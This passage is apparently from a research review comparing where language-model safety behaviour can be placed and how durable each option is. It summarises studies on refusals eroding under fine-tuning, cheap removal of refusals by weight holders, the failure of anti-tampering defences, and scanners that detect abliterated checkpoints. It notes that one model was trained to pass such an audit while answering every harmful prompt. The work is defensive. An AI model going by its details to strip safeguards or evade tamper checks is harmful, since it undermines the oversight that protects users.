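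Results from separate papers can't reliably fill the gaps in this comparison because the tests differ too much. For example, two teams trained safety adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on WildJailbreak. Mou and colleagues reported harmful answers to 0.5% of prompts, while Sun, Yu and colleagues' figures imply 22.4%. The teams' figures for the model without an adapter already differed widely, at 18.3% and 34.8%, so much of the difference may come from the choice of prompts, the judge or the settings. A steering result from a third paper, which used another mix of jailbreaks, can't be ranked against either.

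A fairer comparison holds one quantity fixed and measures another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies over-refusal, tunes the strength of two steering methods until they are about as safe as the other methods it compares. Without this matching, a method can look safer just because someone set it to refuse more.

### Ordinary customisation

In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) measured how harmless customisation affects a model's existing safety. They trained small modules on ordinary conversations and then tested whether the models still refused harmful requests. None of the modules contained a safeguard, so the study can't show which kind of module would hold safety behaviour best.

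The researchers compared four methods. LoRA and IA3 are adapter methods, and IA3 learns vectors that rescale keys, values and feed-forward activations. The other two, prompt tuning and its variant P-tuning, place trained vectors in the input. LoRA is by far the most common. Of nearly 50,000 configuration files the researchers collected from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, about 48,000 were for LoRA and 640 for prompt tuning.

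The researchers applied the methods to four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, using about 20,800 training examples at a time, and repeated each setting three times. Of the 264 resulting models, they discarded 10 that failed numerically and 19 that had lost most of their conversational ability, leaving 235. The safety test had 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and a guard model judged the answers.

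Averaged over all 235 models, the share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. That average combines improvements with large losses. LoRA and IA3 mostly preserved safety or improved it slightly, while prompt tuning and P-tuning tended to reduce it. IA3 preserved safety significantly better than prompt tuning and P-tuning, and LoRA did significantly better than P-tuning. Results varied most for P-tuning, with a standard deviation of 10.88 points, compared with 3.08 for IA3.

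The choice of model mattered about as much as the method:

| Model | Safe answers before customisation | Effect of customisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 93.9% | Little change with any method |
| Gemma 7B | 92.1% | The only significant average decline |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | A small average gain |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | Often safer with LoRA or IA3, but the largest losses with P-tuning |

These are changes from different starting points, so Mistral could gain many points and still be less safe than Llama after a small loss. Mistral's documentation describes no safety training, so customisation had less safety behaviour to damage and more room to improve it.

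The overall scores also don't show losses in particular categories. P-tuning made models less safe in all 11 categories, and prompt tuning did so in seven. Answers about child abuse and adult content were among the safest before training, but had some of the steepest average declines in safety. Each category has only 30 requests, so one changed answer moves a model's score by 3.3 points, but the pattern held across many models.

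Taraghi and colleagues suggest that adapters leave existing safeguards more intact than input methods do because input methods alter the model's input directly. Alternatively, unfamiliar vectors may weaken refusals regardless of their training, as Alfarra and colleagues' random prefix did. Also testing each model with an untrained prefix would help separate the effect of adding the vectors from the effect of training them.

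Training another 96 models on programming examples also significantly reduced overall safety compared with the original models. These models did not differ significantly in safety from matching ones trained on conversations.

An individual LoRA adapter can weaken a model's refusals even though LoRA does well on average. *Steering Awareness* (2025) used LoRA to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to detect steering of its activations. The training had nothing to do with harmful requests and included ordinary instructions as a way to preserve the model's behaviour. Even so, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 1% to 23% in tests without steering.

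A provider that runs the fine-tuning can intervene while it happens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) describes a method that limits how far training changes the model's predictions for tokens important to safety. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to classify news articles, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. When they added 500 safe examples, harmfulness was still 15.7%, 46.0% and 84.5% on three tests. With their method it was 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.0%, but the model classified news less accurately, at 87.8% compared with 90.8% with the added safe examples. Someone who trains a downloaded model can leave this protection out.

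### Full access

Someone who holds the weights can run the model without a separate safety adapter, prefix, steering step or guard model. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that guard models are still useful in deployment but can't prevent anyone from changing the weights. Only safety behaviour in the weights themselves is left to test against someone with this access.

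Removing safety behaviour has been cheap for years. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites work that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing, and other work that removed a closed model's protections through its provider's fine-tuning service. The provider can withdraw a model that a customer has altered this way, but nobody can recall published weights.

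Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to measure how well refusals withstand such changes. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had trained to be more robust. The nine attacks all assume full access, and include harmless fine-tuning, several kinds of harmful fine-tuning and one attack on the model's internal representations. For each model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on lost accuracy.

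Each of the 21 models had an average StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under its most damaging attack. The score is not an attack success rate, but it shows that no model kept its refusals against every attack. Harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 when all the weights were updated, so an attacker doesn't need to update them all. The attack on internal representations was much less effective on models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

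Ordinary post-training did not consistently make models harder to tamper with. Post-trained Qwen3 models were usually less harmful after an attack than the corresponding base models, while Llama 3 models showed the opposite pattern. The Llama models refused at similar rates after the attacks with or without post-training, so the difference seems to arise because the post-trained models gave better answers to harmful requests once they stopped refusing.

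Of the five robust versions, TAR reduced worst-case harmfulness the most, from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by more than half. Another version, CRL, kept its accuracy and lost less safety under harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 for harmfulness compared with the ordinary model's 0.35. Under malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85.

The published versions might have been poor examples of their methods, so Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Tuning two of the defences against a weakened attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, worked better. With Booster, one of the tuned defences, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 after the weakened attack instead of 0.56, but a Llama 3 base model still scored 0.41, down from 0.56. Against the full-strength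 LoRA attack, every tuned and untuned version scored at least 0.82. The defences may therefore help against a small amount of harmful data in an otherwise ordinary training set, but not against a determined attacker.

Larger models were no safer. Under harmful LoRA training, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-weight versions. These checks are evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but they used only one or two kinds of attack, so they aren't a full comparison of large and small models.

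### Why the defences give way

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviews fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning and sorts them by what they are meant to prevent. Some are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn this behaviour but are meant to make it lose its general abilities at the same time, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

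Several defences of both kinds simulate an attack during safety training. In simplified form, they minimise

$$L_{\text{defence}}(\theta) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda\,R(\theta')$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $L_{\text{ordinary}}$ rewards both refusals and useful answers, and $\theta'$ is the weights after a simulated attack. The penalty $R$ is large if the attacked model behaves in a way the developer wants to prevent, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. The simulation may last for only one training step or a short series of them. The formula puts no penalty on what happens later, and a real attacker can continue for as long as they like.

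Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models and trained each defended model on harmful examples for much longer, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, and its StrongREJECT score rose by an average of 0.372. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528.

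However, "more harmful than at the start" includes small increases, the smallest being 0.022. A defence called VAA kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr, below 0.07 throughout, but the defended model was much less capable from the start, scoring 0.425 on general ability compared with 0.664 for the undefended one. In some other runs, harmfulness rose while ability fell, which is partly what defences of the second kind are meant to achieve. Each setting had a single run, and the attack used one dataset.

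Defences against harmful training may also fail to cover other modifications, because developers design each one around a particular kind of attacker.

TamperBench and this experiment both concern refusals. Knowledge that a model never learned takes longer to restore, as *Deep Ignorance* found.

### Detecting altered models

A company that downloads a model may be able to detect tampering even if the developer can't prevent it. The simplest check is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If any part of the file changes, so does the hash. If the downloaded file's hash matches the one from the original developer, the file is intact. But companies often compress weights or convert them to another format, which changes the hash even when nobody has tampered with the model's refusals.

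Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, proposes checking the activations instead. The scanner, AMS, runs pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts through a model and measures how far apart their activations are along the direction that separates them:

$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

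The $\mu$ terms are the two groups' average positions along that direction, and $\sigma$ is their pooled standard deviation. If the averages are 6 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the separation is 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5 and gets the most serious warning if it is below 2. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on a data-centre GPU.

AMS classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71%) in a test where Messenger set the thresholds without using the model under test. Two of the four errors reflect questionable labels more than a failure to detect weak safety. One of these was a Mistral model labelled as standard instruction-tuned, which complied with 95% of harmful requests and received the most serious AMS warning. The other two errors were altered models that passed although they complied with nearly everything. In one, the alteration had turned the direction that separates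 the groups without bringing the groups closer together. A second AMS check, which compares directions with those of a trusted original, detected this change. The last model kept both the separation and the direction, so it passed both checks.

This blind spot probably matters for ordinary fine-tuning too. AMS mainly measures whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues concluded that benign fine-tuning mostly leaves this recognition intact but disrupts the path from recognition to refusal, so a model that had lost its refusals this way might still pass the scan. The measurements are also imprecise. For 26 of the 42 separation scores Messenger calculated, the uncertainty range crossed the passing threshold.

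Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines activations with a check on the weights. The audit needs a trusted reference model. Its activation measure is the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in the suspect model, divided by the same gap in the reference. A value near 1 suggests that the refusal direction is intact, and a value near 0 suggests that someone has removed it. The second measure looks at the difference between the two models' weights:

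$$E_1 = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the difference, which give its strength along separate directions, and $\sigma_1$ is the largest. The audit averages this over matrices from the middle layers. Strengths of 3, 2 and 1 give $9/14$, or 0.64, while a change confined to one direction gives 1. Edits that remove refusals tend to be concentrated, so they score highly.

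Hurtado tested the combination on 57 models whose refusals had been removed and 37 with harmless changes. It caught 53 of the 57. When Hurtado set the threshold without using any models from the family under test, it caught 90% of the models with refusals removed and wrongly flagged 11% of the others. At those rates, if one model in a hundred on a large site had its refusals removed, only about 8% of the flagged models would be correctly flagged. Hurtado therefore recommends the audit as a first filter that prompts a closer look.

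The weight measure doesn't distinguish concentrated changes that remove refusals from those that add them, so it might also flag a merged low-rank safety adapter. The audit fails if whoever altered the model chooses the reference, so the publisher must sign the reference. Someone who holds the weights can also train the model to avoid detection. Hurtado showed this with one small Qwen model, which passed the audit but gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. A clean scan is therefore weaker evidence than a matching hash, and neither replaces testing the model's answers.

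### Costs and access compared

Ostermann and colleagues rate ways of adapting a model on eight criteria. The most useful here are reversibility and compute efficiency, which covers both training and serving. They call their ratings "indicative rather than definitive". The table lists training and serving compute separately and adds ease of update and the four levels of access. The reversibility ratings are theirs, except the one for pretraining. A dagger marks a judgement that goes beyond the ratings and measurements.

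| | Weights, pretraining | Weights, post-training | Separate adapter | Learned prefix | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Very high if it needs a new run | Moderate to high† | Low | Low | Very low if computed from averages |
| Serving cost | None | None | 22–24% more time in one test | 2.5% more time in the same test | Negligible for a constant vector |
| Reversibility | Hard† | Hard | Easy | Easy | Easy |
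| Ease of update | Very hard† | Hard, needs new weights† | Easy, needs a small file† | Easy, needs a smaller file† | Easy, but needs new tests† |
| Text-only user | Stays active | Stays active | Stays active | Stays active, may fade in long conversations† | Stays active, but a trigger may miss requests |
| Fine-tuning customer | Eroded least in tests on small models | Often erodes | Depends on how the provider combines it with the tuned model† | Same as for an adapter† | Same as for an adapter† |
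| Operator | Can't switch it off | Can't switch it off | Can leave it out | Can leave it out | Can leave it out |
| Holder of the weights | Can often undo refusals, but missing knowledge takes longer to restore | Can remove it | Can leave it out | Can leave it out | Can leave it out |

"Stays active" means only that a user can't disconnect the safeguard, not that it works. An adapter merged into the model's weights mostly belongs in the post-training column, although it costs less to train.

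The entries for fine-tuning customers are the least certain. A provider could keep a separate safety component active on a customer's tuned model, but a component made for the original weights might have a weaker effect on the tuned ones.

Safety changes that are easy to reverse are usually also easy to update, since both depend on keeping the safety component separate. Updates can still interfere with one another. Ostermann and colleagues note that combining several LoRA modules cleanly remains difficult, and the attempts to stack three safety prefixes mostly failed.

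### Three deployers

A closed provider keeps the weights and runs the model on its own computers, so users can only send text unless it also offers fine-tuning. The provider can therefore put safety behaviour in any of the four places without worrying that users will remove it. Reversibility is mostly an advantage here. If a new jailbreak spreads, the provider can quickly add a small adapter or prefix, then include the fix in the next round of post-training. Merging the adapter into the weights saves serving time, which matters a lot with millions of users. The main weak point is fine-tuning. A provider that offers it can screen the training data, limit how training changes the model's refusals and test each customer's model before serving it. The provider also has to protect the weights from theft, because a thief would have the same access as anyone who downloads an open model.

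When a company downloads an open model and runs it for its own customers, those customers can only send text, but the company can change anything, so its own mistakes become a large part of the risk. It may download an altered copy, weaken the refusals while teaching the model a task, or forget to load the safety component after an update. To detect an altered copy, the company needs to check the download against a hash from the original developer and perhaps scan the model. To limit the damage from training, Taraghi and colleagues recommend starting from a model with strong refusals, preferring LoRA or IA3 to the input methods, and testing each category of harm separately afterward. The company can reduce the risk of forgetting the safety component by merging its safety adapter into the model's weights. If it uses a prefix or a steering vector, it can send the model a fixed set of harmful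 requests at each restart and stop the launch if the refusal rate has dropped.

Arif and colleagues intended their policy patches for companies like this one, which lack the staff or hardware to train a model. If the company has already fine-tuned the model, though, it needs to retest the patch on its own version.

A lab that releases weights can't rely on any component that users have to switch on. It can publish a safety adapter or a recommended system prompt, and careful companies will use them, but anyone who wants harmful answers can leave them off. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences applied during or after fine-tuning need central control, which the lab loses once it releases the weights. Only the behaviour in the weights remains, and current refusal training doesn't withstand tampering. The lab should therefore measure how dangerous the model is with its refusals removed,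 and use the result to decide whether to release it. If the model is too dangerous, the lab can keep the weights private or try to leave the dangerous knowledge out during pretraining. Leaving it out has worked in small models on narrow subjects, but becomes harder when the knowledge overlaps with useful skills.

Refusals in a released model still protect users who never try to remove them. Safety pretraining, or distillation from a model like SafeLM, may also be worthwhile because it can help refusals survive harmless fine-tuning. This helps the careful company in the previous example more than it hinders an attacker. A lab can help such companies further by publishing signed hashes, which also give auditors a reference they can trust.

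### Using several places together

Ostermann and colleagues recommend weight changes for behaviour that should be global and persistent, and steering for temporary or context-dependent changes. Refusing to help with serious harm should clearly be global and persistent. A provider might still add a steering vector or prefix while it prepares a more permanent fix, or to make the model stricter in a product for children. Ostermann and colleagues also warn that steering should be part of a larger system of monitoring and checks.

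How much a second layer adds depends on whether it catches the requests that the first one misses:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If one defence misses 10% of jailbreaks and a second misses 20%, only 2% get past both when their failures are independent. If the second misses everything the first misses, 10% still get past both. Two defences that use the same refusal direction may well fail on the same requests, so adding a steering vector to refusal training could help less than the vector's score on its own suggests. A defence that works differently has a better chance of helping, as circuit breaking did when combined with data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

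False refusals can add up as well. If one layer refuses 4% of harmless requests and another refuses 3%, together they refuse between 4% and 7%, assuming neither changes how the other behaves.

That assumption often fails. Intel's harness made one model less safe on disguised attacks, and Li and colleagues found that steering's side effects on jailbreaks were larger in larger models. A team that combines a trained refusal, a prefix and a steering vector therefore has to test the whole combination, including on harmless requests, and retest it after changing any part.

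The number of safety layers matters much less against someone with operator access. An operator who can remove a prefix can usually remove a steering vector and an adapter too, so three components may be little harder to disable than one. At least one layer has to be in the weights to protect against a careless or hostile operator. Even that layer may only delay an attacker who holds the weights.
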